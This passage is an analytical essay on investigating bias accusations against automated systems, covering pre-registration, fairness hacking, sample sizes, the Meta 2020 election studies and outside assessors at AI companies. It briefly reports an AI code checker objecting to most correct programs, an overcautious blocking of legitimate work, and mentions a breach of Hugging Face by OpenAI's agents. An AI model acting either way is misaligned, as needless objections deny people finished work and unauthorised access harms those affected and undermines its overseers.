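| What causes it? | The rules or code, the data they use, and a record of each step, including human decisions | A paired test can confirm a suspected cause from outside but may miss others | A secure room, or tests that run on the operator's computers |
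| Was it intended? | Internal documents and messages, and interviews with staff | Missing documents can leave the question open | Confidentiality terms that allow publication of the findings, or legal powers if the operator refuses |

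## What should be fixed before the data are seen

Investigators who can see every record and have no stake in the result can still reach different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the records of 2,053 professional footballers. They asked each team whether referees are more likely to give red cards, which send a player off, to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

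The teams reported odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means skin tone makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against darker-skinned players, and nine found no significant effect.

That range exaggerates the disagreement a little. Of the 29 estimates, 25 were between 0.96 and 1.48, and the highest had a plausible range of 0.11 to 79. But even some of the precise estimates conflicted. One team got 1.03, with a plausible range of 1.01 to 1.05, while another got 1.48, with a range of 1.20 to 1.84. A football league could have quoted the first result as evidence that its referees were practically fair, and a campaigner the second as evidence of serious bias.

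The 29 teams disagreed partly about which other facts to adjust for, such as a player's position, height or league, and used 21 different combinations. Neither their expertise, nor their earlier opinions about referees, nor the marks they gave each other's methods readily explained the spread of results, so choosing more expert or more neutral analysts probably would not have solved the problem.

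One dispute arose only after the teams had seen their results, when a team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's club and league might explain why some teams had found nothing significant. There was a good argument against the adjustment, because the data listed only each player's current club and league, while the red cards went back over his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used it to rerun their analyses without it, and let them choose which version to keep. This may well have improved the answers, but in a dispute over bias the losing side would ask whether anyone would have looked for the flaw if the results had gone the other way.

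Pre-registration prevents that suspicion, but it can't guarantee a good plan. Any of the 29 teams could have registered its method in good faith and then reported the same number it did. Where competent analysts disagree about a choice, the plan should name one main analysis and a few alternatives, and the investigators should publish all the results.

### Fairness hacking

The football analysts had no obvious reason to want a particular answer, but the parties to an accusation do. Meding and Hagendorff use the term "fairness hacking" for trying different measures or groups until one gives the desired verdict, then reporting only that one. It resembles p-hacking, in which scientists try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Unlike p-hacking, fairness hacking can work in either direction, because an accused company usually hopes for a result that isn't significant.

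An accuser can test the same measure on one group after another until a disparity appears by luck. At the usual 5% significance level, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one such false alarm. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the twenty results must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which reduces the chance of any false alarm to just under 5%.

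An operator can abuse this correction. The stricter level nearly doubles the number of people an investigator needs to detect a given disparity. An operator that wants to be cleared could request tests on dozens of groups that nobody had complained about, claiming to be thorough. The disparity that people did complain about would then have to meet a much stricter standard. The parties therefore need to agree on the list of tests as well as the correction.

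Someone can also keep the groups the same and try different measures until one gives the result they want. Meding and Hagendorff think countermeasures are still at an early stage. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help much, because the results may not be false alarms. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, both sides' measures described real features of the data. The best a plan can do is specify in advance which measure the verdict will be based on.

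### What to put in the plan

A vague plan, like the public registry entry for the experiment on X's feed, leaves most of these choices open. A fuller plan for the hiring screen might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Allegation | Among applicants who meet the advertised requirements, the screen passes a smaller share of women than of men |
| System version | The version in use on the day of registration, with a copy held by a third party |
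| Measure | The men's pass rate minus the women's, in percentage points |
| Groups | Men and women, as the applicants describe themselves |
| Sample | The next 3,500 qualified men and 3,500 qualified women to apply |
| Exclusions | Duplicate applications and trial runs by staff |
| Missing data | Repeat the analysis under both extreme assumptions about applicants who don't state their sex |
| Threshold | A gap of 5 points |
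| Many tests | One test decides the verdict, and any others are exploratory |
| Result that clears the screen | Every plausible gap is smaller than 5 points in either direction |
| Result that supports the accusation | Every plausible gap is larger than 5 points in the men's favour |
| Any other result | Undecided |

This plan uses people who have not applied yet because an operator usually holds all the past records. The operator can run a proposed test on those records in private and reject any plan it would fail. Accusers can do the same when the data are public, as they were in Broward County. Nobody can try out a test in advance on next year's applicants, as long as the company doesn't change the screen in the meantime. If the investigators have to use old records, the plan should at least state who has already analysed them.

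The threshold is a value judgment, so the parties will probably argue about it. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests looking at how unfair decisions were before the system was introduced. If the company's recruiters used to pass men at a rate 5 percentage points higher than women, the parties could take 5 points as the limit. That limit is sensible for testing whether the software made things worse, but poor for testing whether the software is fair, since the recruiters may have been biased too.

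In the United States, the parties might prefer the four-fifths rule, but its official status is uncertain. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, wants to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The Justice Department has also weakened the EEOC's position. *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates fear a new opinion from the department would make workplace discrimination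 harder to prove.

If the plan refers only to "the current legal standard", its meaning could change during the investigation. The parties should write down the number they have agreed on and whether it is a ratio or a difference. An impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of 10 points when half the men pass, but only one point when 5% of them do.

### How many people a verdict needs

A study can be too small to support one of the possible verdicts, and the investigators can work this out before they start. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed to detect a gap. For two groups of equal size, with pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number in each group is:

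*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). For pass rates of 50% and 40%, exactly at the four-fifths limit, the study needs about 385 people per group. The example at the start of this investigation had only 100 men and 100 women, which gave it about a 30% chance of detecting that gap.

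To clear the screen, investigators need an equivalence test, since a result that isn't significant may only mean that the study was too small. They calculate the range of gaps that are compatible with the data, and clear the screen only if the whole range is within the agreed limit. This usually takes many more people, as these calculations for 80% power show:

| What the investigators want to show | True pass rates | People needed per group |
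|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | 50% and 40% | 385 |
| There is a gap, as one of 20 corrected tests | 50% and 40% | 730 |
| There is a gap | 5% and 4% | 6,700 |
| Any gap is smaller than 5 points | 50% and 50% | 1,700 |
| Any gap is smaller than 5 points | 50% and 48% | 3,400 |

The plan for the hiring screen uses 3,500 people per group because a fair system may still have a small gap. With that many people, the plausible range extends about 2 points on either side of the measured gap. A measured gap below 3 points would clear the screen, while a gap in the men's favour would leave the question open if it were between 3 and 7 points and support the accusation if it were above 7.

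With 100 men and 100 women, the range would extend almost 12 points each way. Even if the screen had passed exactly 50 of each, a study of that size could not have shown that it met the 5-point limit. The study could only have shown that the screen exceeded the limit or left the matter undecided.

The usual test has the opposite weakness. It assumes the system is fair unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so a small study favors the operator. Singh and colleagues note that a company auditing itself might prefer to swap the two hypotheses, which would let it conclude that its model is fair. When investigating an accusation, it makes sense to run both tests so that neither side can win just because the data were poor.

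Other measures may need larger samples. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts who has a high income. Comparing the share of actual high earners it correctly identified in each group took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing the share of each group it predicted to be high earners. An employer with 300 applicants a year can't supply 7,000. The investigators could combine several employers that use the same software and settings, or submit matched pairs of invented applications, which usually requires fewer cases. If neither is possible, they should tell both sides at the start that the study probably can't clear the screen of bias.

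### A registered plan for testing language models

Alseelawi and Aljumaily registered Qistas, their Iraqi protocol for language models, on 29 October 2026 and have not yet published results. Their plan still shows how much investigators can settle beforehand and how large a bias even a careful test may miss.

One of the four registered hypotheses is that a model refuses requests about one group more often than the same requests about another. The plan calls for 50 pairs of requests. A pair is informative only if the model answers one request and refuses the other. With 15 informative pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if about 84% of the refusals fall on the same group. An earlier version had 30 pairs and could have detected only a split of about 91% to 9%, so Alseelawi and Aljumaily enlarged it. Even with 50 pairs, the test would probably miss a model that refused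 requests about one group three times as often as the other, unless at least 30 pairs were informative.

They promise to report these limits next to any result that shows no effect. That is honest, and few operators or accusers do it. But such a result still doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because a model could pass and still have a bias that most people would consider serious.

Another hypothesis concerns stereotypes. The model is told, for example, that two students from different provinces applied for a scholarship and that one of them missed the deadline. It must say which one, or answer that nobody can tell. Alseelawi and Aljumaily count only the answers that name a student, and compare the stereotypical share with 50%. If they counted all three possible answers and set the threshold at a third, a model that always guessed between the two students would fail without being biased,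 because it would pick the stereotypical one half the time. If they had switched to the 50% test after seeing a model fail, it would have looked like a favour to the developer.

They also commit to running every test twice on each model and to treating a hypothesis as supported only if both runs agree. They have postponed comparing the quality of a model's answers about different groups because they don't have a scoring guide or independent raters yet. This seems right, since a hypothesis without a method of measurement leaves the investigators free to choose one later.

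Before testing any model, Alseelawi reviewed 58 draft questions, arranged in 25 groups, against a checklist, and 24 of the groups failed at least one check. Aljumaily reviewed the same questions separately, accepted four groups and rejected one outright. Three questions included instructions to do what they were meant to measure, such as describing two communities "with the same depth and style". In five groups, the Iraqi dialect versions were empty placeholders. All three refusal pairs were about the same theme.

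An operator could have used any of these faults to dismiss an unwelcome result. Because the reviewers found them before running a model, nobody can say that they rewrote the questions to change the outcome. They have since expanded the collection to 201 questions but haven't finalised it. They plan to register a digital fingerprint of the final version and a list of the models before the first run.

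Both designers of Qistas also belong to the team building Iraq's first large language model, which someone may later test with Qistas. They disclose this and promise to mark any result for that model. The registered plan limits how much they could favor their own model, although they still write the questions.

### Whether advance commitment changes results

The most striking evidence comes from medicine, where Kaplan and Irvin (2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

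Registration required the researchers to name the main outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure of heart health. Without registration, the researchers could have presented one of those measures as the main outcome, and the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that this comparison can't show that registration caused the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same period, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute also became more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, researchers compared treatments with a placebo about equally often in both periods. Still, 8% is low even for big trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120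 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so the 25 heart trials may have been unusual in ways unrelated to registration.

Some psychology journals publish registered reports, which they accept on the strength of the plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. The difference is large, but researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for repeating studies they doubt. Registered reports also guarantee publication, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a fixed plan from the effect of knowing that a disappointing result will be published.

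In both fields, researchers mostly wanted positive results, and they got fewer of them once they had committed to a plan. In an investigation of bias, the operator usually wants a finding of no bias. If plans work by removing the freedom to choose, they should reduce false findings of no bias as well as false findings of bias, but neither comparison tested this.

### Surprises, rehearsals and abandoned plans

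A fixed plan could make investigators overlook a harm that nobody foresaw. Suppose they registered a comparison of men and women, then noticed that the hiring screen rejected nearly all women over fifty. They should be free to look for such patterns, but they can't confirm a pattern with the same data in which they found it. The simplest solution is to divide the records at random before anyone examines them. The investigators can search one half freely, register whatever looks suspicious, and test it on the other half. If half the records are too few, they can wait for new applicants.

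Some discoveries are too urgent for that. If a hospital's triage program seems to be sending home heart attack patients from one group, the investigators should warn the hospital the same day. They can do this without announcing a finding of bias if they make clear that the pattern is unconfirmed.

Publishing a plan also lets an operator adjust its system to pass the test without changing anything else. Investigators can avoid this by publishing only the plan's digital fingerprint and the date, then revealing the text after the test. Anyone can then check that the text matches the fingerprint.

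The parties can't agree to a plan they haven't read, so it is usually better to seal only the test cases and the testing dates. Qistas's designers intend never to publish at least half of the versions of their questions. However, an operator that fails can't check whether the hidden questions were fair.

Sealing also makes a new kind of cheating possible. An investigator could deposit ten sealed plans, each with a different measure, and open only the one that gave the desired result. To prevent this, the registry should list every sealed plan and open them all on a fixed date.

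Investigators sometimes register a plan and then ignore it. They may have good reasons, such as an operator replacing the system halfway through, and a strict ban on changes would force them to carry on with an analysis they knew was wrong. It is better to allow changes and record the date of each one, the reason for it, and whether anyone had already seen the results. Alseelawi and Aljumaily promise a public list of such changes.

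*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how this can work in a set of studies about an AI model that checks other models' code. Dong numbered the planned departures from the registered plans, named the two analyses that had not been registered, and reported that five hypotheses had failed by rules set in advance. In one study, the checker objected to 69% of the correct programs. Some objections were that a program solved only one step of a problem, even though that was all it was supposed to do. Dong registered a second test with clearer instructions, in which the figure fell to 36%, and published both results, so readers who think the new instructions were too generous can still use the first figure.

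Investigators of bias should do the same and publish the result of the original analysis next to the amended one whenever they can still run it. If the verdicts differ, the investigators should explain why they prefer the new one, and an outside reviewer should check the explanation. A public registry also makes it harder to hide an entire investigation. If New York's hiring auditors had registered their plans, anyone could have seen which audits had begun and asked why some employers never posted the results.

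## What independent reviewers can add

An independent reviewer is a third party who checks an investigation without running it. If the investigators depart from a registered plan, a reviewer should judge whether they had a good reason. Reviewers can approve the plan before testing, observe the work, or rerun the analysis afterwards. These checks catch different mistakes, though people tend to call them all "independent review".

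Checking the plan takes the least effort of any independent review, because nobody has to redo any work. A plan reviewer can notice that the sample is too small to clear the operator, or that the chosen measure favours one side. They can't tell whether the investigators will follow the plan or whether the operator will hand over genuine data.

An observer attends meetings and reads emails, so they can see an operator pressure the investigators or refuse them data. Very little of this would appear in a final report. But the observer misses conversations inside the company and may never learn of a problem that nobody mentions.

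A reviewer who reruns the analysis can find errors in the code and see whether the result survives other reasonable choices. But if the data are wrong, rerunning a correct analysis will repeat the wrong answer. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that in an earlier project Meta, which owns Facebook, accidentally gave academics bad data and effectively ruined their research. The engineers who rechecked Gujarat's pollution audits avoided this problem by taking new measurements.

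### The Meta 2020 election studies

In 2020 Meta and a group of outside academics began to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. They planned 17 papers. In some of the experiments, consenting users deactivated their accounts or saw posts in chronological order instead of Facebook's algorithmic order.

The terms gave unusually strong protection to the academics' independence. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over each paper. The team pre-registered its studies. Meta covered the costs, but the academics took no money from it, and some of them had long criticised the company. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first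 results until a few weeks before publication.

The project also had an observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He attended about 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team, and read emails, drafts and the journals' reviews. He concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that other projects should not copy it. He explained why in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

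The academics never had users' raw data. They checked Meta's code and could watch on a shared screen while its researchers ran an analysis. Meta also refused to let them design and test new features, so they could study only changes such as switching the algorithm off.

One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

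Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. An innocent explanation is that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Still, the first four papers led to many headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions. Wagner said the academics could instead have started with a broad description of what people saw on Facebook, which would have taken longer.

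Readers of the published papers could not have learned any of this without an observer. Wagner couldn't prove that Meta had acted in bad faith, but he described what happened in enough detail for others to form an opinion.

An operator can also quote an observer in its own defence. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) cited Wagner's statement that the changes to people's feeds had not reduced polarization. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed that the studies added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner was free to answer, and told Hendrix that Clegg's claims went further than the papers did. He added that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone for polarization.

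### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

One of the four papers compared Facebook's algorithm with a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The chronological feed did not substantially change people's political attitudes, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

A year later, other academics pointed out that the algorithm had not been operating normally. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, which the earlier paper had not reported. Jackson (2024) describes some of them in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. For example, when Facebook's software flagged a post as possible hate speech, it showed the post to fewer people, and the reduction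 grew with the estimated probability. Other changes demoted publishers with low ratings for news quality.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that covered the months before and after the experiment. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would still have reduced untrustworthy content compared with the chronological feed, but by about 22% instead of 41%.

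This calculation is rough, and the true effect could be quite different. The fall began on election day, nearly six weeks into the experiment, and Facebook had reversed some of the changes by early December. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. But a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the fall. Nobody can calculate what the usual algorithm would have done to people's political attitudes.

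Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The researchers stood by their methods and results, Jackson reported, and pointed out that they had warned against interpreting the results as simply as Meta did. The paper had also acknowledged that a different algorithm might have produced different results. That warning is fair, but it would not lead a reader to suspect that the algorithm being studied had changed partway through.

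*Science* did not correct the paper, and its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted. He and a colleague instead wrote an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), so that people who looked up the paper would learn of the concerns. This seems about right, because the researchers had reported what they measured, and the problem was how far readers could generalise from it.

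### Would a reviewer with different powers have caught it?

Anyone planning an experiment on a live platform can predict that the operator may change something, even though a plan reviewer could not have predicted the 63 changes in the summer of 2020. As a condition of approval, the reviewer could have required a dated log of every major change to the feed and a rule for analysing the results if one occurred. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, although the academics registered their plans in advance.

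An observer might have caught the problem by reading the Wall Street Journal, which described Facebook's emergency measures in October 2020, while the experiment was running. But Wagner's job was to observe the research project, not the engineers who ran the feed. An observer with the right to question those engineers would have had a much better chance of catching it.

Rerunning the original analysis would have reproduced the 40.9% figure exactly. Bagchi and colleagues noticed the change because they had another dataset that covered a longer period. They depended on Meta for that dataset too, and as of September 2024 Meta had not updated it since 2022.

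According to Jackson, who worked for the congressional committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol, the committee did get the full list of changes, with their dates, from Facebook. But it didn't publish the list, and a leaked memo describes only 12 of the 63 changes. A reviewer with legal powers would therefore have uncovered the problem, but the public would have learned about it only if the reviewer also had a duty to report it.

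If Meta told the academics about the changes, as its statement suggests, a reviewer would have needed only the much weaker power to insist that the paper list them.

With a log of Meta's changes to its algorithm, researchers could have compared the weeks before and after each change and told readers which version they had tested. This would not have required Meta to freeze the algorithm for an experiment, which it could reasonably object to because it had to protect its users during a dangerous election.

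Permission can also lapse. US Senator Markey complained in a letter to Meta that the company was not repeating the partnership for the next presidential election. Outsiders who wanted to check whether the first results still held had to do so without the partnership.

### What AI companies let outsiders publish

In 2026, several AI companies agreed to similar arrangements covering the safety of AI models, not bias. An operator accused of bias might offer the same terms.

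In October Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto those conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

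OpenAI followed in November with four groups of assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these arrangements with Meta's studies and with the outside inquiry into the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Goyal and colleagues describe.

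| | Meta's 2020 studies | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over three years to the first papers | Eleven weeks for its first report under the arrangement | Six weeks | Six days, with three researchers |
| What outsiders could examine | Code and results, but not raw data | Internal data and documents, and about 15 interviews with staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Evidence on seven agreed questions, without querying the main model |
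| What the company could keep out of the report | Material that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal duty | Confidential information | Non-public information and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Any non-public information |

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, published in November, shows how much redaction can matter. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When a British parliamentary committee asked why, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She refused to give the committee the full report, and accepted that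 this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

A reviewer with access to an operator's private documents could check whether they support its public claims about bias. METR made a similar check of a claim about research speed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was only just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

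METR has also found a useful way to report redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

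OpenAI's terms are tighter. It approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether they may see anything more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, and many researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, but welcomes the programme because the company started it voluntarily and chose credible assessors.

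Transluce has good terms in two respects. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the board that oversees OpenAI, and can take disputes to that committee. Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

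The Hugging Face inquiry had the weakest terms, although it followed an actual incident. Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation of the breach, so nobody else could fill the gaps. California requires AI companies to report some serious incidents, but its definition of a reportable incident was too narrow to cover this one.

### When ten reviewers are worth fewer than two

An operator might offer to have ten AI systems review an investigation. This would be cheap, and ten approvals would look impressive, but the systems may all make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives a formula for how many independent reviewers such a panel is worth:

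effective number of reviewers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same things. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A thousand would be worth slightly less than two, because the result cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

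The formula comes from survey sampling, where asking ten members of one family is less informative than asking ten strangers. If each reviewer misses an error with probability *p*, the share of a panel that misses it has variance *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. For *m* independent reviewers, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

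It assumes that all the reviewers are equally likely to miss an error and that every pair is equally correlated. Real panels are less uniform, and the 0.5 is only illustrative. But the paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

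Correlation between reviewers' misses has a large effect even with two reviewers. If each misses 20% of errors independently, both will miss 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, both will miss 12%.

Shared mistakes matter especially in a dispute about bias. Suppose ten AI reviewers, all built on a chatbot accused of political bias, have to judge whether the investigation of that chatbot was fair. If the chatbot mistakes one party's opinions for neutral ones, the reviewers probably will too. Adding one reviewer with a different background could be more useful than adding a hundred more built on the same chatbot.

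Human reviewers can also make the same mistakes as one another. In a classic experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Three economists from the same department may well overlook the same problem. The best way to find out whether reviewers miss the same errors is to plant known errors in a draft and record which reviewers catch each one.

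### Rules for the report

The operator must still be able to answer whatever reviewers find. Both the operator and its accusers should receive the draft report on the same day and have a fixed time to point out factual errors. Pymetrics had 30 days, which seems reasonable. The investigators should correct any real mistakes, print both replies with the report, and publish on the agreed date even if one side hasn't answered.

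OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a report on a hiring screen, because the screen may go on rejecting people unfairly while the company works on it.

Someone other than the operator should decide on redactions. A company that decides alone can remove embarrassing facts along with secret ones, and outsiders can't tell the difference. Instead, the operator would propose each redaction with a reason, and a judge, regulator or jointly chosen lawyer would read the full text and rule on it. A lawyer may not know which details would help a competitor, so the lawyer should be able to hire a technical adviser, and the operator should have a quick way to appeal. *Frontier AI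 Auditing* recommends that boards, and sometimes regulators, receive the unredacted report. This helps, although a board has its own reasons to protect the company.

Some information should never be redacted from a bias report, including the size of the disparity, the number of people tested and the standard applied. Upstart's contract should not have kept such figures secret. If an operator can't reveal them, the report should say that outsiders can't verify its finding.

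The investigators should also commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. Some companies will refuse an investigation on those terms because they fear lawsuits, which is a real drawback. But a good result benefits a company much less if it could have buried a bad one. A public list of planned studies also helps, because anyone can ask about the ones that haven't appeared. The Meta project planned 17 papers, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six, the latest from December 2024. Slow work may explain the gap.

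Investigators should share their code and as much of the data as privacy allows. Operators may worry that hostile analysts will search the data until they find something damaging, but the registered analysis should still determine the verdict, and later analyses can also help the operator. For example, another of the Meta papers concluded that Facebook's algorithm increased ideological segregation, meaning that it led liberals and conservatives to see different news. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a 2023 letter to *Science*, argued from the paper's evidence that the algorithm did not increase segregation overall.

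The critic could make this argument because the paper gave results both for whole websites and for individual articles. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) explains that the two can differ enormously. If liberals and conservatives read different articles in the same newspaper, an analysis of websites will make their reading look much more similar than it is. If the researchers had published only one set of figures, nobody outside the project could have measured the difference.

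When the data are too private to publish, a reviewer should be able to go to the data and run their own commands, rather than watch the operator's staff run them on a shared screen. Wagner also wants legal protection for employees who tell outside researchers how a platform works. This could solve the problem he observed at Meta, where the academics had to know what to ask for.

A small employer could not pay an observer for anything like the 500 hours Wagner spent watching Meta's researchers. For an ordinary hiring screen, one person could check the plan and another could rerun the analysis in a few days. An observer is worth the extra cost when the operator holds all the data and its accusers already distrust it.
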